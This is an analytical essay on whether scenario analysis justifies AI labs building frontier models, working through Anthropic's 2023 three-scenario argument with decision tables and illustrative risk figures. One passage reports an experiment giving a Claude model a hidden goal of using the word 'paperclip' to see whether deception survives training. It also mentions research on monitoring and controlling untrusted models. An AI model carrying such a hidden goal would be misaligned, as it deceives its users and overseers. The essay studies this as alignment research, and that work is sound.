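# Scenario analysis as a justification for building frontier AI models

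## How an argument from scenarios to a strategy works

Scenario analysis is a method for planning when the future is uncertain. The planner describes several ways the world might be, works out how each course of action would fare in each of them, and chooses after considering all the results. Some of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) use this method to defend building it. They hold that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they explain what they would contribute if making it safe turned out to be easy, hard, or impossible. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an argument of this type in 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has made a similar one. Critics answer that companies can adjust such reasoning until building looks valuable in every scenario, and that nothing could then count against it.

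### Why a frontier lab needs a justification

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. Few companies can afford to do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. A lab has to raise that money from investors or customers, so it is a business as well as a research group.

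Alignment is an AI system's tendency to use its abilities as people intend, or in keeping with their values and norms. Depending on the context, "people" can mean the developer, the user, or society at large. A very capable misaligned system could cause what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls loss of control, where AI operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. How hard this will be to prevent is an open question, and the scenarios in the labs' arguments are mostly guesses about the answer.

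Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, that the company is in a "peculiar position" because it develops AI while believing that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. They call this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety. They also concede that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

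In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists losing control of AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among the risks of AI. He argues that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. Days before the essay appeared, some Anthropic researchers warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

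Developers' incentives are a second reason to ask for a justification, regardless of how dangerous AI is. In *Anthropic*, a page of reading notes on the company's 2023 argument, Matuschak complains that the argument never discusses incentives. Founders, funders and employees all stand to gain from going faster, so a claim that they will hold back needs a good deal of support. Incentives don't make an argument wrong, but when a company benefits financially from its own conclusion, outsiders have good grounds to ask which premises the conclusion depends on and what would change it.

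### A research portfolio and a company strategy

These arguments contain two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that safety researchers should spread their effort over projects that pay off in different scenarios, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) calls this a "portfolio approach", by analogy with an investor who holds many kinds of asset. The second claim is that the company should train frontier models.

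A varied portfolio of safety research does not require a company that builds frontier models. A university department or a government institute could hold the same portfolio without training a frontier model, with some people improving training methods, others looking for ways those methods fail, and others preparing evidence to persuade governments if the failures looked impossible to fix. Conversely, a lab could train the largest models in the world and base all its safety research on one guess about how alignment will go.

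Anthropic concedes that its preference for learning about safety by experiment does not by itself require frontier models, because experiments on smaller models could conceivably be enough. But it argues that they are not enough in practice, for several reasons. Large models differ in kind from small ones and change in sudden, unpredictable ways. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and Anthropic gives the example of debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Researchers also need to see how methods behave as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, the company expects that only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of it.

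These are decent reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but justifying a company that trains them takes a further argument, which Anthropic gives in a footnote. It argues that researchers who want to study a model's inner workings or retrain it must develop systems in-house, because sending a model questions through its developer's interface is not enough. Such access is indeed too limited for that work, but there are other options besides in-house development. Open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, allow both kinds of work, so Anthropic's argument holds only if those models are too far behind the frontier to be informative. Labs can also let outsiders in. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators access like that of employees. Their job is to check on the company, which is narrower than doing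 safety research, and they can do it only because a frontier lab exists and has agreed. Still, the arrangement suggests that people can have deep access to a model without owning it.

Owning a frontier lab also has drawbacks that a research portfolio lacks. In 2023 Anthropic named the main one, which is that research motivated by safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It weighed this against the danger that too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the same tension from the position of a leading company. The hope is to start a "Race to the Top", in which other labs copy responsible practices to compete for staff and customers. A leader has more influence on other labs' practices, but it also accelerates the field.

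So the case for the company needs premises that the case for the portfolio does not. The 2025 post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, tries to reconstruct them. The first belief it attributes to Anthropic is that keeping far more capable systems aligned is probably not that hard. Others include that misuse of AI by totalitarian regimes or rogue actors is fairly likely and very bad, that powerful AI built in the West would not be bad in the same ways, and that quick experiments work better than trying to think far ahead. In this reconstruction, staying at the frontier gives the company a place in negotiations among powerful actors.

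This is a critic's reconstruction, and Anthropic might well dispute it. If it is roughly right, the two claims differ in their assumptions as well as their scope, because the case for the portfolio starts from not knowing which scenario is true, while the case for the company depends on a view about which scenarios are likely.

### The decision table

In decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, a table is a standard tool for keeping such premises apart. Each column is an action the chooser can take. Each row is a scenario, a way the world might be that the chooser does not control, and each scenario has a probability. Each cell holds the outcome of taking that action in that scenario, with a number for how good the outcome is.

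The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the idea with the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. The table below uses the entry's numbers for the first two actions and adds the raincoat.

| Scenario | Probability | Take the umbrella | Leave it at home | Wear a raincoat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.6 | 5 (dry, encumbered) | 0 (wet) | 7 (dry, a bit warm) |
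| It stays dry | 0.4 | 5 (dry, encumbered) | 10 (dry, free) | 8 (dry, a bit warm) |
| Expected value | | 5 | 4 | 7.4 |

The expected value of an action is the average of its outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the probability of its row. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking it has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value, which here is taking the umbrella.

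The choice depends on how much better or worse the outcomes are, as well as on their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats the umbrella example with values of 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking free and dry. The ranking of outcomes and the 0.6 chance of rain are unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4. The chance of rain above which the umbrella is worth taking has risen from one half to two thirds. A chooser who only lists which outcomes are good and which are bad, without saying how good or how bad, has therefore not given enough information to settle the choice.

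The baseline is the alternative one compares an action with. An umbrella looks sensible if the baseline is going without, but silly if the baseline is a raincoat. A list of what an action would contribute in each scenario therefore proves rather little, because it omits how the alternative would do in the same scenarios. An umbrella keeps its owner dry in every kind of weather, but a raincoat might do so too.

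An action dominates another when it is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. The raincoat dominates the umbrella because it is better both in the rain (7 to 5) and in the dry (8 to 5), so no weather forecast could make the umbrella the better choice. The raincoat does not dominate going without, which is better on a dry day (10 to 8), so the choice between those two still depends on the forecast. Someone who has shown that one action dominates another can ignore the probabilities when choosing between them, and no evidence about which scenario is true could change that choice.

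The argument works only if the choice of action does not affect how likely each row is. Carrying an umbrella meets this condition because it does not change the weather. Suppose, though, that a student draws up a table with the rows "I pass" and "I fail". Not studying seems to dominate, since studying is tiresome in both rows, but studying changes the odds of passing. A lab's table would go wrong in the same way if its rows were "AI causes a catastrophe" and "it does not". Amodei makes a related point when he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology. A lab can avoid the error if the rows describe how hard the alignment problem is, which no company gets to choose, and the cells describe the results a careful or careless builder would get.

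### The same table for a frontier lab

An analyst compares training frontier models with a baseline. For each scenario, the analyst subtracts the value of the baseline from the value of training and multiplies the difference by the scenario's probability, then adds up the results across scenarios. Training has the higher expected value if the total is positive.

People disagree about which baseline to use. Amodei compares the overall risk from AI with what it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. That comparison is natural, but it leaves out other options. The same people could do safety research behind the frontier or use their reputations to argue for a halt, and either might be better than building frontier models. The baseline also includes a forecast of what everyone else would do. Askell and colleagues describe a bet that assumes powerful AI will arrive with or without Anthropic. If one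 lab's presence makes its rivals move faster, the lab causes some of the danger, and the comparison should count that danger against it.

People also disagree about probabilities. One person might put the chance that alignment will need a pause of ten years or more at 5%, and another at 15%. Whether that difference affects the decision depends on the values in the cells. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful frontier lab leaves the world 1 unit better than the baseline if no such pause is needed, and 9 units worse if it is, because the lab has helped to speed everyone up. At 5% the sum is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so the lab should build. At 15% it is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5, so it should not. The break-even probability is 10%. If the harm is 3 units instead of 9, the break-even probability rises to 25%, and both people would agree that the lab should build despite their disagreement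 about alignment.

An observation, such as a test result or an accident, should shift the probabilities of the scenarios to the extent that it is more likely in one scenario than in another. If building dominated the baseline, no such shift could make not building the better choice. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, does not claim that it does. He believes that safe AI is possible and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That implies that not building is the better choice in at least one row of the table, and that a lab ought to stop if that row becomes probable enough. A lab that defends its strategy with scenarios can therefore reasonably be asked which entry in the table, which probability, or which observation would make not building the better choice.

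## Anthropic's 2023 argument from three scenarios

Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety* on 8 March 2023. The company was about two years old, and all seven of its founders had worked at OpenAI, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, held it back for safety research, and only recently begun to deploy it.

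Anthropic's argument starts with two beliefs. The first is that AI may soon become very powerful. Anthropic noted that the computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and it expected roughly another thousandfold increase over the next five years. Largely on that basis, it put the chance of developing broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. The second belief is that nobody knew how to train a very powerful system to behave well reliably. People overseeing a system more competent than themselves would struggle to spot its bad decisions, much as a chess novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

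### The scenarios and Anthropic's role in each

Anthropic thought that making advanced AI safe could turn out to be anything from very easy to impossible, and it divided that range into three scenarios.

In the optimistic scenario, safety failures have very little chance of causing a catastrophe because existing methods are already largely sufficient. One method Anthropic names is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. Another is its own method, Constitutional AI, in which an AI system supplies much of the feedback by following written principles. The main remaining dangers are misuse, toxic output, widespread automation and shifts in international power.

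In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. At the easier end, researchers make good progress by refining methods like Constitutional AI. At the harder end, the most promising approach is mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of a neural network's computations into a form people can understand.

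In the pessimistic scenario, AI safety is an essentially unsolvable problem because people cannot control a system that is broadly more intelligent than they are or choose its values. Anthropic concludes that in this case "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems." It also mentions a "near-pessimistic" scenario, where the right response could be to halt AI progress while everyone works on safety.

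Anthropic then describes what it would do in each case. If safety is easy, its work matters less, but the company would bring the benefits of AI sooner, reduce some everyday harms and perhaps help policymakers with the political and economic risks. If safety is hard but achievable, Anthropic would identify the dangers, find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread those methods. If safety is impossible, it would gather as much evidence of this as it could and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

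The same research programme is supposed to serve all three scenarios, because it seeks better ways to make AI safe and to measure how safe it is. If the safety methods keep failing, that suggests the problem may be insoluble, and the measurements could convince other people of this. The design is sensible, because a group that worked only on training methods would have little to offer if no training method worked.

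The last two roles depend heavily on other people, though. Safe training methods help in the intermediate scenario only if rival labs use them, and Matuschak complains that Anthropic never explains why other labs would pay attention to its safety work. The pessimistic role is even more fragile, because its value depends on the alarm chance, the probability that a lab in a pessimistic scenario recognises it, says so, and is heeded in time. If the alarm comes late or rivals ignore it, the world has one more company that has been building the dangerous technology.

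### The step from research to building

Put as premises and conclusions, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Very powerful AI may arrive soon, and nobody knows how hard it will be to make it safe.
2. Better safety methods, and better ways to measure safety, would be useful in every scenario.
3. So safety researchers should spread their work across the scenarios.
4. Much of the most important work requires frontier models.
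5. It also requires developing those models in-house, so some institution has to train them and give priority to safety.
6. The good this institution does outweighs the harm it does by advancing AI.
7. So Anthropic should train frontier models.

Anthropic gives a version of every step except the sixth, where it says only that weighing the danger of acceleration against the danger of falling behind is "a balancing act".

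The scenarios appear only in the first three steps. If somebody proved that the intermediate scenario is the true one, researchers could drop the projects meant for the other two, but steps 4 to 6 would be about as strong or weak as before. The argument would give no one a reason to train a frontier model if step 4 were false and researchers could do everything important on smaller models, even though the three scenarios would remain just as plausible and the portfolio just as sensible.

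Anthropic does not say in the essay that the three scenarios justify building frontier models. It makes its case for building them before it introduces the scenarios, which appear in a section about how to spread research effort. Readers can easily get the impression that the scenarios are a justification, because Anthropic describes what it will do in each one, and it trains frontier models in all of them.

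### How much safety research needs the frontier

Anthropic gives four reasons for step 4. The worst problems may appear only near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, researchers need to see how methods change as models grow, and convincing evidence that large models are dangerous has to come from large models.

The second reason requires models above some level of ability, which models behind the frontier eventually reach. A method that needed one of the largest models in 2023 could run on a fairly ordinary one a few years later. The third reason requires models in a range of sizes, with the largest as large as possible.

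The first reason is stronger, but it mixes what a model can do with how people use it. In the copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a footnote by Anthropic gives examples of conditions that some dangers might depend on. Some are abilities that weak models may lack, such as understanding their own situation or making long-term plans. Others are choices about use, such as deploying systems in fast-changing, high-stakes settings or granting them a lot of autonomy. Researchers could study some of those choices with a model that another company had built.

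The fourth reason is probably the hardest to answer, since an experiment on a small model may not persuade anyone that a large one is dangerous. Yet for some of its own research on dangerous behaviour, Anthropic planned to deliberately train traits such as deception into models too weak to do much harm, and it did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm.

Vox described a project of this kind in July 2023. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was preparing a version of Claude with a public goal, such as answering questions helpfully, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether the deception would survive reinforcement learning from human feedback. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, warned against assuming that it would, because ordinary training might remove it. Hubinger replied that if the deception disappeared,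 the researchers might not have tried hard enough to produce it. The experiment needed a fairly capable model that the researchers could retrain, though it is less clear that the model had to be one of the best in the world.

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a 2026 report on the forum LessWrong, tests step 4 against published safety research. Its author collected 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 and had a language model score how much each one's central result depended on frontier models. Of the 477 it could score, 13 (2.7%) needed a frontier model. In another 157 (32.9%), stronger models helped, but weaker ones were enough to establish the main finding. The other 307 (64.4%) used models behind the frontier or none at all.

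Anthropic's position has more support in some parts of the data. The share of work that needed a frontier model was 7.3% among the most cited quarter and 8.9% in research on monitoring and controlling untrusted models. Frontier labs also produced 52% of the highly cited work, against 36% of the work overall. But 86.5% of the 104 interpretability papers needed nothing at the frontier, which is awkward for the argument because Anthropic relies more on interpretability as the scenarios get harder. The early interpretability successes it cites also came from small models. Some of its staff had studied vision models before they joined, and the company then extended the approach to small language models. However, someone eventually has to show that an interpretability tool works on the large model that people are worried about.

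I would not treat these percentages as precise, because the author checked only ten of the scores by hand and agreed with five, though none of the disagreements were about whether a frontier model was necessary.

The record also omits unpublished work inside the labs, which probably depends most on frontier models. It ends in 2025, so it offers little evidence about problems that appear only when models approach human-level ability. But it does undermine the general claim that safety research has to happen at the frontier, since most of that research was done elsewhere, even though better models often helped.

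The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in September 2026 Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. He thought that an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His remarks are compatible with the view that safety research needs good models, but they suggest that it does not need a stronger one every few months.

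Step 5 depends on Anthropic's footnote that access through an interface is not enough. This is true of interfaces, but it leaves out open-weight models and deeper access for outsiders. Anthropic gives another reason for wanting a company in a single sentence, which says that safety research is not enough because someone also has to build an organisation that knows how to put the latest research into real systems quickly. A university would find that difficult. Anthropic does not develop this point, although it supports owning a lab more directly than some of the four reasons do.

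Anthropic's later explanations emphasize a different reason for building frontier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints a reply in which Amodei writes that the strategy "has always been" a race to the top, and that this works far better for a company at the frontier. The 2023 essay does not give that reason, though it does say that if alignment research makes models more valuable, other developers may invest more in safety. The change affects how the strategy can be tested, because evidence against step 4 would have damaged Anthropic's 2023 case, but a company that also wants to influence its rivals could accept the same evidence and keep building.

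### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic acknowledges that its whole picture of rapid progress may be wrong, and that working on AI may have biased it. It also warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Good behaviour in today's models is therefore weak evidence that safety is easy. Anthropic expects the two kinds of scenario to be very difficult to tell apart, even with interpretability.

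Anthropic writes that the signs of a pessimistic scenario may be sudden and hard to spot, so we should "always act under the assumption that we still may be in such a scenario" unless there is sufficient evidence that we are not. This puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks safety is achievable. Together with the statement that nobody should build very advanced AI in the pessimistic scenario, this seems to rule out building such systems until someone has good evidence that they can be made safe.

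Anthropic's rule only requires people to assume that they *may* be in a pessimistic scenario. A company could take that possibility seriously, add some precautions and carry on. Anthropic also doesn't define "very advanced" or "sufficient evidence". It did not believe that the systems of 2023 posed an imminent concern, so training them was consistent with the rule, but the essay doesn't explain how to tell when training a later model would break it.

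The rule is also in tension with the fourth reason for frontier access. If only large models can provide convincing evidence about large models, a lab has to build them to learn whether it should have. A lab could instead increase capabilities in small steps and test at each one. This works if warning signs appear before the dangerous abilities do, but Anthropic warns that they might not.

### What the argument leaves out

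The essay does not give probabilities for its scenarios, which a full decision table would need. The figure of more than 10% concerns when human-level AI might arrive, not how hard such AI would be to make safe. A member of Anthropic's staff, replying to readers on LessWrong, described the company's average view as close to "a uniform prior over possibilities" but declined to give an official distribution.

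The 2023 essay also lacks a proper baseline. It does not compare a world that contains Anthropic with one where the same people work behind the frontier, either overall or for each scenario. Askell and colleagues supplied a baseline in 2026 with the phrase "if powerful AI is coming regardless", and they cite the 2023 essay for the argument. But the essay forecasts only that progress will probably continue, and raises the concern that too much caution would slow safety research.

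Anthropic's account also omits the downsides of building frontier models. In the table below, the middle column follows that account, and the right-hand column adds downsides that a critic might raise.

| Scenario | Contribution Anthropic claims | Possible cost of another frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Earlier benefits and fewer everyday harms | Faster disruption of jobs and politics |
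| Intermediate | Safe training methods that others can use | Less time to complete the safety work |
| Pessimistic | Evidence of danger, and an alarm | Less time before someone builds a system that nobody can control |

Anthropic defines the intermediate scenario as one where enough focused work prevents a catastrophe, so anything that shortens the time available for that work could turn a success into a failure. Anthropic tried to limit how much it shortened that time by initially delaying Claude's release and by generally not publishing research that makes models more capable. It did not estimate how large its remaining effect was.

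Finally, the essay does not name a finding that would end the strategy. Anthropic says that the failure of its safety techniques would be a key indicator of a pessimistic scenario, but does not specify which techniques would have to fail, how badly, or for how long. It promises to change direction if other work looks more promising, and to move resources as it learns which scenario is true. Both promises concern its research portfolio, and Anthropic could keep them without reconsidering whether to train the next model.

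Still, Anthropic wrote in 2023 that there is a scenario in which very advanced AI must not be built, which limited its argument for building frontier models. It also said that it planned to make commitments that outsiders could check. It would develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if they could meet safety standards, and it would let an independent organisation evaluate their capabilities and safety. It made a pledge of this kind later that year, and dropped the central promise in February 2026, as Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point* reports. Part of its explanation was that responsible developers who paused while others went ahead "would lose their ability to do safety research", so the premise it had used to justify building frontier models in 2023 had become a reason not to stop.

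## The objection that the argument fits any evidence, tested with numbers

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic gave no probabilities for its three scenarios, no baseline, and no estimate of the harm it might do by speeding up the field. One commenter on Anthropic's LessWrong post of the essay argued that the company had left itself enough room to conclude that building is good whatever the objection. Anyone can test part of this charge by filling the gaps with numbers and looking for where the case for building fails.

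### The exchange on LessWrong

A reader asked how likely Anthropic thought each scenario was, what evidence it had, and how it was preparing for a near-pessimistic one. Christopher Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, answered in terms of "a uniform prior over possibilities". A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before looking at the evidence, and a uniform prior treats every possibility as equally likely. Olah justified it by saying that there were plausible stories for many different outcomes and no real empirical evidence yet on the question.

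With equal odds, the pessimistic scenario had a chance of about 33%, which Olah called "absolutely terrifying". Olah thought that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that scenario. Even so, Anthropic was putting more of its research into the easier scenarios, because progress there took the least effort. A project might raise the chance that things go well from 20% to 30%, which Olah called a way to "grab probability mass". Olah also argued that the easy work prepares for the hard work. In many pessimistic scenarios, simple safety methods appear to succeed and then fail in subtle or abrupt ways, and researchers can't study such failures until they have the simple methods.

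A critic replied that actions which suit one scenario can do damage in another. If alignment is easy, scaling (training ever larger models) does little harm. If it is nearly impossible, or if deception appears abruptly, rapid scaling is very risky. Read charitably, the critic said, the uniform prior meant that Anthropic took every view seriously. Read uncharitably, it gave Anthropic enough "free parameters and wiggle room" to conclude that scaling is good, because Anthropic could answer any objection by moving to a different scenario. (A free parameter is a number in a model that the modeller can set at will.) The critic also complained that Anthropic would keep scaling even in the pessimistic scenario, to sound the alarm, and had hardly explained how the alarm would work.

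The critic also objected to Anthropic's reasoning from surprises. In one of the company's papers, models could barely add three-digit numbers until a slightly larger model got about 80% of the sums right. Anthropic treated such jumps as a reason to study large models, whereas the critic thought they were a reason to stop scaling and work out how OpenAI's GPT-4 had gained abilities that GPT-3 lacked. Both conclusions have some merit, because an unpredictable model is more informative to experiment on and also more dangerous to train. A lab that counts only the first effect can treat every surprise as support for its strategy. Replying to another reader, Anthropic said it expected some continuity, since even abrupt changes tended to happen over roughly tenfold increases in computation, but it did not rule out extremely abrupt ones. In 2026 a commenter called the critic's proposal a missed opportunity,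 saying that new abilities had become too fuzzy to study the way one can study addition.

The critic was a little unfair to Olah, who was asked how Anthropic distributed its research and answered that question. Olah never argued that scaling was acceptable because the optimistic scenario might be true, and the critic presented this only as a guess about what Anthropic was thinking. The exchange therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic reasoned this way, though it does show that nothing Anthropic had published would have stopped it from doing so.

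Other readers were more sympathetic, though more to the portfolio approach than to Anthropic itself. One thought it reasonable to work where progress is easiest, but said a full calculation would also consider how neglected each kind of research is. Another found the approach sensible for anyone unsure which scenario was true, and suspected that its opponents were mostly people who felt confident of the pessimistic scenario or had a favourite research agenda. This reader expected the case for frontier models to be more contentious. The reader found it "kind of dangerous" that the people best able to judge whether frontier work was necessary were the people doing it, and suggested that independent oversight might help. A third reader called Anthropic's worldview cogent, but thought 33% was a high probability for a scenario that the company might be accelerating towards.

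### Who decides to build

One commenter raised a problem that would remain even if every lab were honest. Suppose several groups estimate how hard alignment is, each with some random error. The groups that err toward optimism will be the most willing to speed up AI in exchange for a better chance in the middling scenarios. The labs that exist are then a biased sample of the groups that considered starting one.

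This is a version of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom and colleagues described in a 2016 paper. When any one of several well-meaning groups can act alone, the chance that at least one does something harmful rises with the number of groups. Suppose the true value of starting a frontier lab is −1 and each group's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. One group has a 16% chance of estimating that the value is positive, and the chance that at least one of five independent groups does so is 58%.

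*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the result depends on the groups being irrational. A rational group would recognise that its decision to act matters most when the others have held back, and that their restraint is evidence against acting. It would therefore require a higher estimate before acting. This correction is harder to apply to AI because several labs are already building. A new lab might treat their decisions as evidence for building, even though some of those labs may share its errors or want the revenue.

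### A worked example

The table below gives illustrative probabilities of a catastrophe in each scenario, with and without one more frontier lab. The alarm chance, q, is the probability that the lab's warning works in the pessimistic scenario.

| Scenario | Without the lab | With the lab | With the lab if q = 0 | With the lab if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Intermediate | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
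| Pessimistic | 60% | 80% − 30 points × q | 80% | 56% |
| Average at equal weights | 33.7% | 37% − 10 points × q | 37% | 29% |

In the intermediate scenario, the lab's safety methods cut the risk by 10 points. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can make the technology safe, so the only protection is not to build it. Without the lab, people avoid building it 40% of the time, which leaves a 60% risk. With the lab, competition raises the risk to 80% if the alarm fails, but the risk falls to 50% if the alarm succeeds.

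If the three scenarios are equally likely, building gives the lower total risk when q is above 1/3. In the pessimistic scenario alone, the lab does more good than harm only if q is above 2/3. If q is between 1/3 and 2/3, a lab can defend its strategy overall while admitting that it makes the pessimistic scenario worse.

These thresholds are hard to meet because q combines several steps. If recognising the scenario, announcing it and persuading others were equally likely to succeed, each given success at the step before, each would need a probability of about 69% for q to reach 1/3 and about 87% for it to reach 2/3. q also depends on whether anyone has the power to respond. In discussing SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety, the LessWrong commenter aysja estimated that sounding the alarm made up about a third of Anthropic's safety case, given equal odds for the scenarios. aysja argued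 that governments rarely restrict a company over harm that has not yet happened, so Anthropic was making its own warnings less effective by opposing enforcement before any harm occurs. Anthropic opposed it on the grounds that the science was too young for prescriptive rules and that officials might enforce the wrong ones. Even if that is right, a lab that argues against such powers should lower its estimate of q unless it can name another way for people to act on a warning.

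The table also shows when evidence about alignment could change the decision. If q is 0.5, building adds 5 points of risk in the pessimistic scenario and removes 10 in the intermediate one, so building is better unless the pessimistic scenario is more than twice as likely as the intermediate one. A lab that starts from equal odds should therefore stop after an observation that is more than twice as probable in the pessimistic scenario as in the intermediate one (a likelihood ratio above 2). If q is 2/3 or higher, no observation about alignment should make the lab stop, because building is at least as good in every row. On these numbers, a lab that would keep building however hard alignment looked must assume a very high alarm chance, at least 2/3.

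Two people can both use a uniform prior, agree about every risk in the table, and still disagree about whether to build because they divide up the scenarios differently. Anthropic described a continuous range from very easy to impossible and divided it into three, but it also mentioned a near-pessimistic scenario. Giving that scenario its own row, with the same risks as the pessimistic row, makes four equally likely rows and raises the break-even value of q from 1/3 to 1/2. Splitting the intermediate scenario into its easier and harder ends instead makes building the better choice at any q above zero. The critic's complaint about free parameters is correct on this point.

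The table counts only catastrophes, so it leaves out ordinary benefits such as earlier medical treatments. If someone valued these benefits in the optimistic scenario as much as a 10-point cut in catastrophe risk, building would again be the better choice at any q above zero. That valuation may be defensible, but a lab that relies on it is making a different argument from one about preventing disaster.

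### Bending the table

The numbers make it easier to see how a defender could reach the same conclusion whatever the facts. There are at least four ways, and a person could use any of them without meaning to deceive.

One way to make the argument fit any evidence is to switch scenarios between objections. Suppose q is 0.2, so that total risk is 35% with the lab and 33.7% without it, and the lab should not build. If someone objects that another competitor will bring an uncontrollable system closer, the lab answers that its safety methods reduce the risk in the intermediate scenario. If someone doubts that rivals will use those methods, the lab answers that the world will need its warning if safety is impossible. If someone doubts that anyone would listen, the lab answers that alignment may well turn out to be easy. All three answers could be true, and building would still be the wrong choice.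 To meet the first objection, the lab would have to stay in the pessimistic scenario, admit that its presence adds 14 points of risk there, and show that its gains in the other scenarios outweigh this. Critics can do the same in reverse by answering every claimed benefit with the pessimistic scenario, as if its probability were 100% rather than 33%.

A defender can also switch baselines between rows. Suppose that instead of building, the lab's founders could either do safety research behind the frontier or campaign for a halt. The figures in the "without the lab" column above apply to the campaign, and q is still 0.2.

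| Scenario | Build frontier models | Research behind the frontier | Campaign for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Intermediate | 30% | 28% | 40% |
| Pessimistic | 74% | 75% | 60% |
| Average at equal weights | 35.0% | 34.7% | 33.7% |

Building is the worst of the three options overall. A defender could make it seem at least as good as "the alternative" in every row by changing the alternative between rows. They would compare building with the campaign in the intermediate row, where it wins by 30% to 40%, and with research behind the frontier in the pessimistic row, where it wins by 74% to 75%. But the founders can't switch alternatives this way, because they have to pick a course before they know which scenario they are in.

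Assumptions about rivals are the most important part of the baseline. Suppose rivals would build anyway, which raises the risk without the lab in the first table's pessimistic scenario from 60% to 75%. At equal weights, total risk is then 38.7% without the lab and at most 37% with it, so building has the lower risk at any q, even if the alarm never works. Anthropic used a claim about rivals when it dropped its pause pledge in 2026, and this change to the table shows how much such a claim helps a lab's case. If rivals would build anyway in the pessimistic scenario, they would presumably do so in the intermediate one, and the analyst needs to check that the 40% already allows for it. A critic who keeps the 60% while assuming determined rivals everywhere else biases the table against building.

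The simplest way to make the argument fit any evidence is to count benefits and leave out harms. Removing the 20 points that competition adds in the pessimistic scenario from the original table makes the risk with the lab 60% − 30 points × q. For every value of q, that is no higher than the 60% risk without the lab, so no discovery about the difficulty of alignment could count against building now. Omitting that one number is enough to produce the situation the critic complained about. Anthropic's 2023 list of contributions had the same omission. aysja later made a similar complaint in reply to *The Checklist*, a post by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman giving his personal view of what succeeding at AI safety would involve. Bowman had written that Anthropic's safety work depended in large part on access to frontier technology. aysja accepted that such access had some safety benefits but asked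 whether they outweighed the harms.

Finally, a defender may mistakenly ignore the possibility that building frontier models changes the scenarios. This mistake is harder to see than the others because the conclusion can be wrong even when every number in the table is right.

### The sure-thing principle and its limit

Reasoning one scenario at a time has a respectable basis in decision theory. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out a rule now called the sure-thing principle. If someone would prefer an action after learning that an event will happen, and also after learning that it won't, they should prefer the action without knowing which. Savage's example was a businessman considering whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He finds that buying would be right if the Republican won and also if the Democrat won, so he doesn't need to wait for the result.

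When q is 0.8, the principle seems to justify building. The risk across the three scenarios is 1%, 30% and 56% with the lab, against 1%, 40% and 60% without it. Building lowers the risk in two scenarios and leaves it unchanged in the other, so a lab might conclude that it doesn't need to know which scenario is true.

The conclusion follows only if the action does not change the probabilities of the scenarios. One property purchase does not affect the result of a presidential election, but a student who decides not to study is less likely to pass.

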